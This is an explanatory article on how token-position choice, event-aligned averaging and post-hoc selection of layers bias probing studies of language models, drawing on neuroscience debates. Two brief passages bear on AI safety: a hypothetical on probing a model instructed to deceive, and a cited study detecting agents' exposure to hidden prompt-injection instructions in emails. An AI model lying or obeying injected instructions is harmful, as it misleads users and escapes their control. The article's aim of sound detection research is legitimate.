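# How the choice of token positions biases claims about when language models represent state

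## What it means to read a model's state at a token position

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers often want to know whether a model keeps track of something the text leaves unsaid at a given point, such as what a box holds after several objects have moved, what mood a character is in, or which answer the model will give. Such a fact is usually called a latent state. To look for one, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, and test whether they predict the state. The model computes new activations for every word, so researchers must also choose where in the text to record them. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that a researcher who chooses badly may conclude that a model lacks information it has.

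### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and a few special markers, such as those that open and close a speaker's turn in a chat. A token position is one token's place in the text. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each position, after each layer, the network holds one vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors make up the residual stream, and h(t, l) is the vector at position t after layer l. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) draws the computation as a grid, with token positions along the bottom and layers going up. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model with 40 layers, the grid has 40,000 cells, and a researcher could read the vector in any of them.

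Two kinds of component change the vector as it moves up the stack. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly adapted, one layer does this:

h′(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(h(1…t, l−1))

h(t, l) = h′(t, l) + MLP(h′(t, l))

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention brings in information from other positions. It compares a query vector at position t with a key vector from every position it can reach, turns the match scores into weights, and adds the weighted sum of those positions' value vectors to the stream at t. *Sightline* (2026) notes that nothing else in a standard transformer moves information between positions. Some hybrid designs include other layers that do.

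In models that write text, attention reaches only the current position and earlier ones, so the vector at a given position cannot reflect anything that comes later. For example, *Grounding Probes* (2026) tried to detect hallucinations, which are unsupported statements in a response. Readings from the last token before the response scored 0.522 to 0.524, where 0.5 is guessing, as expected since the response had not started. Readings from the second-last token of the response scored 0.632 to 0.703.

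Earlier vectors also stay the same when new tokens arrive. The model stores the keys and values of past positions in a key-value cache and reads them from there; *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the past residual vectors as frozen. The cache adds no information of its own, because the network computes every key and value from the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) develops this point formally. If a text describes a box as full and later as empty, the vectors at the first description still reflect a full box, and only vectors at later positions can reflect the change.

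Those later positions may also carry facts that the text stated much earlier. DeLise and Cromelin placed a secret code in a long text and capped the cache at the latest 512 positions, so the code's own keys and values were gone when the model chose among four candidate codes. When the code was just outside the cache, Muse Glimmer 30B still chose correctly in 100% of trials, Mistral 7B in 97%, and Qwen2.5 0.5B in 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The vectors of later tokens therefore held information about the code, far more in some models than in others.

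### What a probe is and how to score it

The standard tool for reading a latent state is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state from activations. A linear probe computes

ŷ = g(W·h + b)

where h is the vector from one position and layer, W and b are numbers the probe learns, and g converts the result into a prediction. The researcher collects texts for which the right answer is known, runs the language model on them without altering it, and saves the vector at the chosen position. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the errors on some of the texts. The score comes from the remaining ones.

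That score has to be compared with a baseline. For a question with eight equally common answers, guessing gives 12.5%. Many studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. Chance is often too low a baseline, however. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed for the contents of beakers after a series of pouring and mixing instructions, and recovered about 75% of them. Always naming the most frequent outcome gave 32.4%, but a probe on an untrained network with random weights reached 64.9%, so training the language model could explain only about ten points of the score.

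Probe accuracy can also mislead when a state is rare. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports probes with 88% accuracy whose "present" predictions were correct only 13% of the time.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a further check, which trains a second probe on random labels that it can learn only by memorising. The gap between the two probes' scores is called selectivity. Studies that compare token positions need their own version of this control, because a probe may infer a vector's position in the text and predict whichever label is common there. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes everything else the probe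 might have learned. The real probes beat these controls by 0.284 AUROC on average in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were detecting more than position.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the model uses it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) test for use by activation patching. They overwrite a vector with one from a different text and check whether the model's output changes.

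### One short text, several places to read

Consider a text in the style of the box problems that Tang and colleagues study:

> The cup is in Box 1. The key is in Box 2. Put the ring into Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 1. Box 1 contains the

The right continuation is "ring". A researcher who wants to know whether the model represents the contents of Box 1 could read at any of these places:

- The object word, "ring", in the third sentence. The text has not yet named a box, so no vector here can hold the ring's destination. A probe that beats chance anyway is exploiting some regularity in the data, for instance that Box 1 comes up more often than Box 2.
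- The box number that follows. This is the first position at which the instruction is complete.
- The full stop. It adds no fact, but models sometimes gather information at punctuation. Dimofte and colleagues cite earlier work that found the sentiment of a text partly summarised there.
- The final "the". The question is now known and the next token must be the answer. A probe may succeed here because it detects the word the model is about to write, which is not the same thing as a record of the boxes.
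- An average over several positions, such as every mention of Box 1. This mixes vectors from before and after each change.

The correct label for a probe also changes with the token position. As a text progresses, Box 1 might hold the cup, then the cup and the ring, then only the ring. A probe trained at an early position cannot learn to predict the final contents if the model's state there depends only on the text so far. Li, Nye and Andreas could read each beaker's final contents from its opening description because they used the encoders of BART and T5, which process a text in both directions. The same position would not work in a present-day chat model, which processes text only from left to right.

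*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a correction that shows how much token position can matter. The first readings came from a newline that followed the word "assistant" and was identical in every prompt. Moving to the last token of the text that described the choice raised probe accuracy from about 93% to 99.2% and the length of the vector separating the two classes from 2.62 to 30.30.

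Dimofte and colleagues compared positions within the written reasoning of two models steering an agent through a grid. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, while well-chosen positions beat random ones by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer. There seems to be no rule for choosing the best position in advance. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) compared the last token with an average over the response and found that the better option varied by benchmark.

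### Five claims that need different evidence

Readings like these support at least five different claims, and papers do not always keep them apart.

The claim that a state is absent is the hardest to establish. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, quotes early studies that took low probe accuracy to mean that a representation lacked the property. *Excess Separability* (2026) more cautiously treats such a failure as weak evidence, and only about the point from which the activations came. A convincing case would need more than one kind of probe to fail, across layers, at every position where the text has already settled the fact. It would also need a positive control, which is other information that the same method does find at the same positions. Tang and colleagues included one by training probes to detect whether the text had mentioned an object at all.

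The grid experiments of Dimofte and colleagues show why a few positions are not enough. They trained a linear probe to predict whether the goal lay to the left or the right of the agent, which stays the same throughout a chain of reasoning. They ranked positions by how strongly the activations pointed towards direction words such as "left", and trained the probe on high-ranking positions. It scored 0.60 in the lowest-ranked tenth of positions and 0.91 in the highest, with chance at 0.5. A researcher who sampled only the lowest tenth would have found almost no evidence that the model represented the goal's direction.

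The claim that a state is *present at position t* is much more modest. To support it, the held-out score at t must be higher than chance, the score from an untrained network and the score from a control for position. The claim implies nothing about the neighbouring tokens.

To say that a state *begins at t*, a researcher needs readings from consecutive positions on both sides of t and a criterion for "represented" chosen before seeing the results. The onset is the first position that meets the criterion. The state must also be truly absent at the positions before t, and showing this raises all the difficulties of the first claim, including that the network might hold the state earlier in a form the probe misses.

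*Persistence* means that a researcher can read the state at every position while it holds, including positions where it has no bearing on what comes next. In the box text, the contents of Box 1 would have to be readable throughout a long aside about Box 2. Reading them just before and after the aside is not enough, since the model could have rebuilt the state afterward. The vectors at the earlier mention of Box 1 stay in the cache, so everything the model can still attend to persists in a trivial sense. The stronger claim is that new positions carry the state too.

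The rival claim is that the model *assembles the state on demand*, from ingredients left at earlier positions, when the text requires it. Tang and colleagues conclude this for their boxes. The claim is plausible: Dimofte and colleagues remark that a model has little reason to hold a whole grid at every token when it can attend back to the grid in the prompt. To support it, the evidence has to show that the ingredients are readable early but the assembled state is not. An intervention such as patching should then confirm that the answer depends on what attention retrieves at the question. Persistence and assembly on demand both predict a high score at the final "the", so a reading from that position alone cannot distinguish them.

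### Two senses of "when"

When a model represents the state can be a question about token positions or about layers. Li, Guo and Andreas give a clear example of the layer question. They trained models to follow a series of reshufflings of a few objects and output the arrangement after each one. A model could apply the reshufflings one at a time, one per layer, so that the result of eight of them would appear at the eighth position after seven layers. Or it could combine neighbouring reshufflings into pairs, the pairs into fours and the fours into eights, and have the result at the same position after three layers. Probing each layer can distinguish the two methods, because the share of arrangements a probe recovers should grow linearly with depth under the first and double with each layer under the second. Li, Guo and Andreas found that the trained models used the second method or a variant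 of it with a shortcut, and they saw no sign of the first.

Token position and layer interact, because attention at layer l reads the layer l−1 outputs of earlier positions. Suppose a state first forms at position 5 in layer 20. Later positions can receive it through attention only from layer 21 upwards. A probe at layer 10 would miss the state at every position, unless the model expressed it in an output token, which is then fed back in at the first layer. The position where a state first appears therefore means little without the layer at which it was measured.

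### The parallel with brain recordings

Neuroscientists have long had to make similar choices about time. They record many trials, each a single presentation of a stimulus, and mark an event in each one, such as the onset of a word. They then cut out a window around the event and often average the windows across trials. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) cites the N400, a brain response timed from the onset of a word, as a classic result of this approach. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) uses windows from two seconds before each word to two seconds after it. For a language model, a text corresponds to a trial, a chosen token to the event and a span of positions to the window. Some studies put model and brain on the same time axis. *Do Models Hear Like Us?* (2026), for example, spaces tokens evenly over the duration of a spoken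 sentence and compares model and brain in windows of 250 milliseconds. The parallel has limits, since layers have no obvious counterpart in clock time and a brain cannot retrieve an exact copy of its activity from three words ago. Electrodes also record only a fraction of brain activity, whereas a researcher with access to a model's activations can save every vector at every position and chooses to read only a few.

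## Lining sequences up on an event and averaging them

Neuroscientists average their recordings around an event because single trials are noisy. Researchers can do the same with probe scores by taking a few hundred texts, numbering the tokens in each from an event such as the end of a question, and plotting the mean score at each position. The resulting curve may not resemble the scores from any single text, so reading it as the course of a typical sequence can be misleading.

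### What averaging does to a response that varies in timing

Suppose every sequence contains the same response r, and the response starts τ tokens after the alignment event. The latency τ differs between sequences, and p(τ) is the share of sequences with latency τ. At position t, a sequence with latency τ has reached the point t − τ in its response. The average over many sequences weights each latency by its share:

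m(t) = Σ p(τ) r(t − τ)

The sum runs over all latencies. It is a convolution that blurs r by the spread of the latencies. Noise that is independent between sequences cancels out.

If a state is absent before some token and present from then on, r jumps from 0 to 1 at that token. The average m(t) is then the sum of p(τ) over all latencies τ up to t, which is the share of sequences that have jumped by position t. If the latency is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, then m(t) = t/20 over that range. The average rises in a straight line from 0.05 at token 1 to 1 at token 20, even though every sequence goes from 0 to 1 in a single token.

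Now suppose the response is a burst that lasts two tokens. A sequence is active at position t only if its burst began at t or one token earlier, so m(t) = 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1 for every position from 2 to 20. At any given token, one sequence in ten has the state at full strength and the other nine don't have it at all, but the average looks like a weak state that the model holds for about twenty tokens. The same ambiguity arises in the debate over persistent activity in working memory.

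There is no way back from the average to the single sequence without further information, because one curve has to determine both p and r. Any curve that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 is exactly the average of a set of jumps, with p(t) = m(t) − m(t − 1). The spread across sequences does carry some of the missing information:

| Single sequences | Average | Variance across sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The same ramp every time | Ramp | None, apart from noise |
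| Jumps from 0 to 1 at varying positions | Ramp | m(1 − m), highest halfway up at 0.25 |
| A random walk with a steady upward trend | Ramp | Grows in proportion to t |

Averaging can also mislead when sequences end at different points. If the sequences are aligned on the question, the right-hand end of the curve averages only the long ones. The curve can then bend because the set of sequences being averaged changes, even if no individual sequence's curve bends.

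### Steps or ramps in the parietal cortex

Neuroscientists have argued over the first and third columns of that table for more than a decade, mostly about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the monkey brain that helps plan eye movements. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches flickering dots, some of which move in a common direction, and reports that direction by looking at one of two targets. Averaged over trials, the firing rates of many LIP neurons rise or fall gradually, and they do so faster when more dots move together. The usual interpretation is that these neurons add up noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound. This process is called drift-diffusion, where drift is the trend that the evidence produces and diffusion is the random variation around it.

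Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, asked whether the ramp might be an average of steps. They fitted two models to single-trial spikes from 40 neurons whose average responses ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk with drift until it hits an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate jumps once, at a random time, from an undecided level to a high or a low one.

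The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better than the ramping model did. By a common rule of thumb, the evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The average responses would have been a poor guide to which model was better, since stepping explained 94% of their variance and ramping explained 78%. The models differed more clearly in how well they explained the variation in firing between trials (R² of 0.40 for stepping and −0.49 for ramping, where a negative value is worse than predicting a constant). When Latimer and colleagues lined trials up on the inferred step instead of the start of the motion, the firing rates were flat on both sides of an abrupt change. They acknowledged that this result alone could not rule out ramps. A procedure that has to find a step in every trial will also find one in a noisy ramp, and lining trials up on those steps will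 make the change look sharper.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in a *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, objected mainly to the time window used in the model fits. The monkey saw the dots for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the fits covered nearly all of that period. From the monkey's accuracy, they estimated that it accumulated evidence for only about 70 to 310 milliseconds, a period that could begin at any point in the trial. The stepping model could place its change at any time, but the ramping model had to start at a fixed time, so a short ramp at an unpredictable moment would count as evidence for a step.

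Shadlen and colleagues also pointed to trials lined up on the eye movement, in experiments where the monkey responds as soon as it is ready. If a step marked the end of the decision, the steps in these trials should coincide, and firing rates should stay at a neutral level until then. On trials with long reaction times, firing rates do not stay neutral. Different neurons could still step at different times during one decision. Against that possibility, Shadlen and colleagues cited experiments that presented the evidence as a sequence of shapes. Each shape changed the firing rate by a graded amount. If many neurons had already taken their only step, the changes should have been smaller for later shapes, but they were not.

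Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in a *Response to Comment* that these points concerned extrapolations they had never made. They had claimed that stepping described the spike trains of most of their neurons better than the diffusion model did. The reply is fair, but their whole case then depends on the two models being well matched.

*Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2016) showed that the original comparison of ramping and stepping models could favour stepping even when the data came from a ramping process. The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one, so its firing rate fell to almost zero and stayed there on trials with strong evidence against a neuron's preferred target. Real LIP neurons level off at around 10 spikes per second. When Zylberberg and Shadlen ran the comparison on simulated drift-diffusion data, it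 correctly favoured diffusion in 31 of 32 data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same kind of simulation, it strongly favoured stepping. *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates* (Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, 2018) describes the more general problem that the ranking of two theories can depend on details of the equations used to represent them.

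Some members of the original team later revised the ramping model in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (Zoltowski et al., 2019), adding a non-zero baseline and a curved relation between the hidden variable and the firing rate. The revised model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model did. For many of those neurons, though, the fitted random walk was so erratic that it was hard to distinguish from a series of jumps.

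Better recordings advanced the argument more than better models did. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023) recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at once in two monkeys, over eight sessions of about 1,700 to 2,900 trials each. They took a weighted sum of the neurons' activity at each moment, which gave one trace per trial. The traces wandered, and their variance grew with time, at first about as fast as diffusion predicts and then more slowly, as expected when there is a bound and firing rates cannot fall below zero. The correlations between earlier and later moments also followed the predicted pattern, after an adjustment for variance that diffusion does not explain.

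Steinemann and colleagues then tested whether the signal was related to the decision. On trials with reaction times of at least 670 milliseconds, they compared the signal between 200 and 550 milliseconds with the monkey's later behaviour. Higher values predicted that the monkey would choose the target on the opposite side from the recorded hemisphere, and would choose it faster. These predictions improved with time. The value at 550 milliseconds contained most of the predictive information in earlier values, as expected if the later value contains the earlier one plus newer evidence.

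For LIP populations in tasks where the monkey sets its own pace, this seems to settle the dispute in favour of gradual accumulation. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, add that the form of the signal depends on the task. When monkeys used separate eye movements to report the end of a decision and its content, largely separate groups of neurons represented each.

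Talluri and Nienborg (2024) note in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* that single neurons might still differ from the population, although they doubt that such differences would matter for behaviour. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond self-paced decisions, since Latimer and colleagues used a task in which the experimenter set the viewing time. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, used a task of that kind with 12 rats, which listened to clicks from the left and right and turned towards the side with more. Recordings from frontal cortex and striatum suggested that activity reorganised suddenly, at a moment that varied widely between trials.

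Luo and colleagues interpreted that moment as the rat committing to a choice, and they could date it on about 35% of trials. When they lined trials up on it, clicks before the moment influenced the choice and clicks after it had almost no influence. When they lined trials up on the start of the sound instead, the influence of the clicks declined smoothly. The model they used to date the commitment also uses the clicks, so the test is not fully independent, but it provides a behavioural check that the step-aligned pictures of 2015 lacked. The same model produces neurons that ramp, step, or ramp and then decline, depending on how strongly each neuron takes part before and after commitment.

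Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) reached a related conclusion about another region of the monkey brain in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*. Averaged firing rates varied widely in shape from neuron to neuron, and a model in which the neurons shared the same underlying dynamics but each had its own response curve accounted for the variation. The shape of an average therefore depends on how a unit responds to the state as well as on how the state changes.

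### Which event sits at position zero

Lining trials up on the response instead of the stimulus sharpens signals that occur at a fixed distance from the response. Averaging still blurs the others, and the result can look like preparation for the response.

In a toy example, a unit is active for exactly one token, three tokens after the end of a question, and has no connection with answering. The answer comes 4, 5, 6 or 7 tokens after the question in 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sequences, so the activity falls 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens before the answer in the same proportions. If the sequences are lined up on the answer and averaged, the unit's activity over the last four tokens before the answer is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which looks like a steady build-up to the answer even though the unit is reacting to the question.

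*Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* (Frömer, Nassar and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this problem in electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages from the scalp. Earlier studies had found a wave over the back of the head that rises towards the moment of response, more steeply when people decide quickly, and had interpreted it as the accumulation of evidence. Frömer and colleagues gave people up to four seconds to choose between two consumer goods. The wave's peak came earlier relative to the response as reaction times grew, because its timing was tied to the appearance of the goods. When the researchers analysed only choices faster than 1.25 seconds, they saw a pattern much like the ramp in earlier studies.

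They then reanalysed four earlier data sets, with 17 to 40 participants each. The usual response-aligned average showed the signature of accumulation in all four. Next they fitted both events together. In simplified form, the recording on trial i is

x(t) = s(t − Sᵢ) + a(t − Aᵢ) + noise

where Sᵢ and Aᵢ are the times of the stimulus and the response, and s and a are the activity tied to each. No significant response-locked signature of accumulation remained in any data set. The method can tell s from a only because the gap between the events varies. If every answer came exactly ten tokens after its question, countless combinations of s and a would fit equally well.

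The result is a strong warning about the method, but it does not show that the brain signal never reflects accumulation. The time between accumulation and either the stimulus or the movement can vary. In simulations by Frömer and colleagues, the joint model assigned more of the accumulation signal to the stimulus as the time between the decision and the movement became more variable. They looked for signals displaced in this way. One data set had a pattern that could be such a signal, and another was ambiguous.

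Sorting by the gap between events is a simpler check. *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics in visual and parietal cortex during passive behavior* concerns activity that ramps up before the next stimulus in a series, as if in anticipation. When the researchers sorted the responses by the interval between stimuli, all of them followed the same path from the previous stimulus until the next one interrupted it. If the ramp were real anticipation, its timing should have shifted with the expected time of the next stimulus.

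### Selecting sequences by how they end

Averaging backwards from an event can produce a build-up even where there is no response of any kind. Let a reading fluctuate around zero, with each value equal to 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh random noise. Readings k steps apart then have a correlation of 0.9ᵏ. If a researcher selects the moments at which the reading has height θ, its expected value k steps earlier is

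E[x(t − k) | x(t) = θ] = θ · 0.9ᵏ

This gives 0.12θ twenty steps before the selected moment, 0.35θ at ten steps, 0.59θ at five and 0.9θ at one. Although nothing pushed the reading upwards, the curve accelerates towards the event because high readings tend to have fairly high neighbours and the selection kept only the high ones. If the event is the first time the reading reaches θ, the earlier values are somewhat lower, since they must all be below θ, but the average still builds up. Symmetry is a useful warning sign, because with selection on a single reading of this noise, the average falls after the event exactly as it rose before it.

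The best-known application concerns the readiness potential, a slow negative voltage that starts a second or more before people make a movement whose timing they choose. Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported in the 1980s that it begins before people are aware of intending to move, and many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of it. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) explained the potential differently in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*. In their model, a weak constant input and random noise feed a leaky accumulator, and a movement follows when the total crosses a threshold. Averaging the fluctuations backwards from the crossings produces the shape of the readiness potential. On this account, the early part of the curve does not mark a decision already made.

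They tested the idea by interrupting people with a click at unpredictable times and asking them to move immediately. The fastest responses followed a slow negative drift that had begun before the click. The drift could not have been preparation for the click, but it is consistent with a signal that already happened to be near the threshold.

If so, such fluctuations should also occur when nobody moves. Travers, Khalighinejad, Schurger and Haggard (2020) searched for them in *Do readiness potentials happen all the time?* They found stretches of EEG that resembled the readiness potential, and these were equally common whether or not voluntary movement was allowed. But stretches with the right time course tended to have the wrong distribution over the scalp, and the same search found similar stretches in simulated noise. The researchers concluded that these stretches were false positives and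 that the findings did not support a purely random origin for the readiness potential.

Even a fluctuation can have a causal effect. Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues (2021), in *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity*, trained mice to wait about 3.3 seconds after a cue before licking for juice. Signals from dopamine neurons ramped up during the wait, steeply before early licks and slowly before late ones. Stimulating the neurons made the mice lick earlier, though not immediately, and inhibiting them made the mice lick later. Selecting by outcome distorts the apparent shape and starting point of a build-up, but an intervention can still show whether the level of the signal affects the outcome.

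Hamilos and colleagues also described behaviour with the hazard rate, the probability of a movement at a given moment among trials that have not yet had one. A forward-looking measure like this includes the moments when the signal was equally high but no movement followed, which an average aligned on the movement leaves out.

### Carrying the argument over to tokens

The studies above concern brains, so what follows extends their reasoning to language models by argument. The mathematics holds for any set of sequences, but how much averaging distorts a particular study of activations depends on how widely the latencies vary and how strongly neighbouring readings correlate.

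Suppose a researcher lines up a model's responses at the point where each states its final answer, then averages the score of a probe for that answer at each earlier position. If the average climbs over the last hundred tokens, support for the answer might have built up gradually in each response, or it might equally have appeared in one step, a hundred tokens before the model stated it in some responses and five in others. A plot with one row per response, sorted by the position of the largest change, would often show which happened.

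With lies, the main danger is mistaking a reaction to an earlier event for a build-up to the lie. The prompt may contain an instruction to deceive, at a distance from the first false word that varies between conversations. In an average aligned on the lie, a reaction to that instruction would then look like a gradual approach to lying, just as the reaction to a question did in the toy case. Aligning on both events and sorting by the distance between them would help to reveal the mistake.

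Lining sequences up on the word "Wait", for example, which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step, selects positions by their outcome. A model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. Suppose that at half of all positions "Wait" has a probability of 2% and some doubt score is 0.2, and that at the other half the figures are 18% and 0.6. The mean score is 0.4 across all positions, but 0.56 where the model writes "Wait", because nine in ten of those positions come from the second group. If scores at neighbouring positions have a correlation of 0.9, the mean score five tokens before "Wait" is already about 0.09 above the overall mean, and it rises to 0.16 above at "Wait" itself. The average therefore shows doubt building up to "Wait", although the scores only fluctuated.

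Language models allow a remedy that brain experiments do not. At a position where "Wait" has a probability of 18%, a researcher can stop the text and draw the next token a hundred times. Around 18 continuations will begin with "Wait", but all hundred share exactly the same earlier activations, so those activations can't explain why some draws produced the word and others did not. It therefore makes more sense to study the probability of "Wait", which the model computes at every position whether or not the word appears. If the model always takes the most probable token, there is no random draw, and researchers have to use comparison positions where "Wait" had a similar score but did not appear.

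The analogy with brains also fails in other ways, most of which help the researcher. Neuroscientists have to average because they can record only a small sample of neurons at once. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that LIP neurons with similar preferences do not lie next to each other, so it was very difficult to record many of them during the same decision. Even the largest session by Steinemann and colleagues recorded only 203 neurons. A researcher can record all of a model's activations, and so can inspect each sequence individually. Running the same text again gives the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. The variation between sequences therefore comes from differences between the texts, including those that random draws introduced, rather than from noise like the brain's. Averaging over texts removes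 those differences.

Probe results from single sequences still need careful interpretation, because the probe makes errors even when the model's computation repeats perfectly. The function that turns a probe's raw score into a probability can also change the apparent shape of a transition. Suppose the raw score rises evenly from −6 to 6 over twenty tokens. The standard logistic function turns this into a probability that stays near 0 for several tokens, climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in about seven, and then stays near 1. A plot of the probability therefore suggests a fairly abrupt switch, even though the raw score rises steadily.

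## Picking the best position after seeing the results

A researcher who has probed every position and layer has a grid of accuracy scores, and the highest one probably overstates the true accuracy at that position and layer. Each score is the true accuracy plus an error due to the limited number of test texts, and the highest score tends to be one whose error was positive. If the researcher reports the accuracy on the same texts, or uses them to test its significance, the finding includes that error. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it.

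### False effects from real brain recordings

In *How to get statistically significant effects in any ERP experiment*, Luck and Gaspelin (2017) demonstrated the problem using event-related potentials (ERPs), which are EEG recordings averaged around an event. They took data from 12 healthy adults in a study that Luck and others had published in 2009. Each person saw 800 letters and digits, one at a time, and pressed a button with one hand for letters and with the other for digits. One category made up 80% of the items. Luck and Gaspelin presented their reanalysis as a study of whether the brain detects repetitions that don't matter for the task. Of the 640 items in the frequent category, 128 supposedly repeated the item before.

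They plotted the average responses to repetitions and non-repetitions and looked for differences. Repetitions seemed to produce a larger P1, an early positive wave, over the right side of the head, and a larger P2, a later positive wave, at central and parietal electrodes.

For the P1, Luck and Gaspelin averaged the voltage from 50 to 150 milliseconds. The overall difference just missed significance (p = 0.051), but it varied by hemisphere (p = 0.011), which justified testing each side separately. The difference was significant on the right side (p = 0.031). For the P2, they used 150 to 250 milliseconds and only the central and parietal electrodes, where they had seen the difference. This was also significant (p = 0.026). The results seemed to show that the brain detects repetitions within about 100 milliseconds.

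The labels were fictitious because Luck and Gaspelin had sorted each person's frequent items at random into groups of 128 and 512, so every difference was noise. They chose windows and electrodes that looked reasonable, but only after seeing where the noise was large. Choosing from the plot amounted to making hundreds of comparisons without correcting for their number. When they ran a separate test at every time point and electrode, many results were significant, but none survived a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

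The paper also warns that the chance of at least one false effect exceeds 50% in many experiments. That figure comes from the number of explicit tests, and it would apply even if researchers fixed every window in advance. With c independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᶜ

An analysis of variance with three factors tests three main effects and four interactions. If there are no real effects and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 30%. The repetition study used two such analyses, so it had 14 tests and a 51% chance. An analysis with four factors has 15 tests. Luck and Gaspelin simulated 10,000 experiments of that kind with no real effects, and 5,325 produced at least one significant result. Choosing windows by eye increases the risk further because it raises the error rate of each test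 above 5%.

They also examined 14 ERP papers published in *Psychophysiology* in the first half of 2015. Twelve reported at least ten tests, and none corrected its analyses of variance for the number of tests. Four gave no reason, or only a vague one, for their choice of time windows and electrodes.

### The best of 160 cells

A modest probing study might cover 4 positions and 40 layers, or 160 position-layer cells. Suppose the state is absent everywhere, so every probe has a true accuracy of 0.50, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one cell passes a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or 99.97%, and on average eight cells pass.

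With 200 test items, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.035. The highest of 160 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.67 standard errors above the mean. The expected best score is therefore 0.50 + 2.67 × 0.035, or about 0.59. A researcher who tested the best-scoring cell as though it were the only one would get a p-value of about 0.004.

Real cells are not independent. Neighbouring layers share much of the residual stream, and all the probes face the same test items, so their errors tend to go up and down together. If every pair of cells has the same correlation ρ, the expected excess over 0.50 shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), and the chance of a false hit falls as well:

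| Correlation between errors | Chance of at least one false hit | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | about 62% | 0.567 |
| 0.8 | about 31% | 0.542 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.500 |

In a real grid, scores are probably more correlated between adjacent layers than between distant tokens. If so, adding a token position to the search inflates the best score more than adding a layer does. The inflation also shrinks as the test set grows. With 20,000 independent items instead of 200, even 160 independent cells would raise the expected best score by less than 0.01.

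*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a real network. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a dead salmon was shown photographs of people in a brain scanner, and an analysis that did not correct for multiple tests found "responsive" regions. The language-model version used BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran it on 300 film-review sentences, averaged the activations over each sentence, and computed how strongly the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several combinations of layer and direction passed the 5% threshold, though the researchers did not expect these to survive correction. A probe they trained on the random network also scored above chance. Correction would not necessarily remove that result, because a random network still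 passes on information about the words in its input.

### How recent studies choose the winner

Current studies commonly test several positions or layers and report the best result, though they differ in which data they use to choose it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had just read a malicious instruction hidden in content such as an email. For each of eight models, they reported the layer that scored highest on their strictest test set, and they disclosed that they had selected it this way. The AUROCs at these layers ranged from 0.934 to 0.979.

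Luck in the search cannot explain scores that high, since random directions averaged 0.46 to 0.59, and the test set for one model contained 22,691 decision points. The scores could still be somewhat inflated, because the decision points came from only 16 combinations of attack, task suite and agent instructions and so provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated points would. For practical use, Dong and colleagues recommend choosing the layer on a separate calibration set.

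The order in which layers and token positions are searched can also affect which position looks best. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared three types of probe and three ways of using token positions: the last token, the average over tokens, and all tokens separately. It first used averaged tokens to find the five best layers, then compared all the combinations within those layers. Averaging performed best, but the comparison favoured it, because the last token might have done better in layers that the first step excluded.

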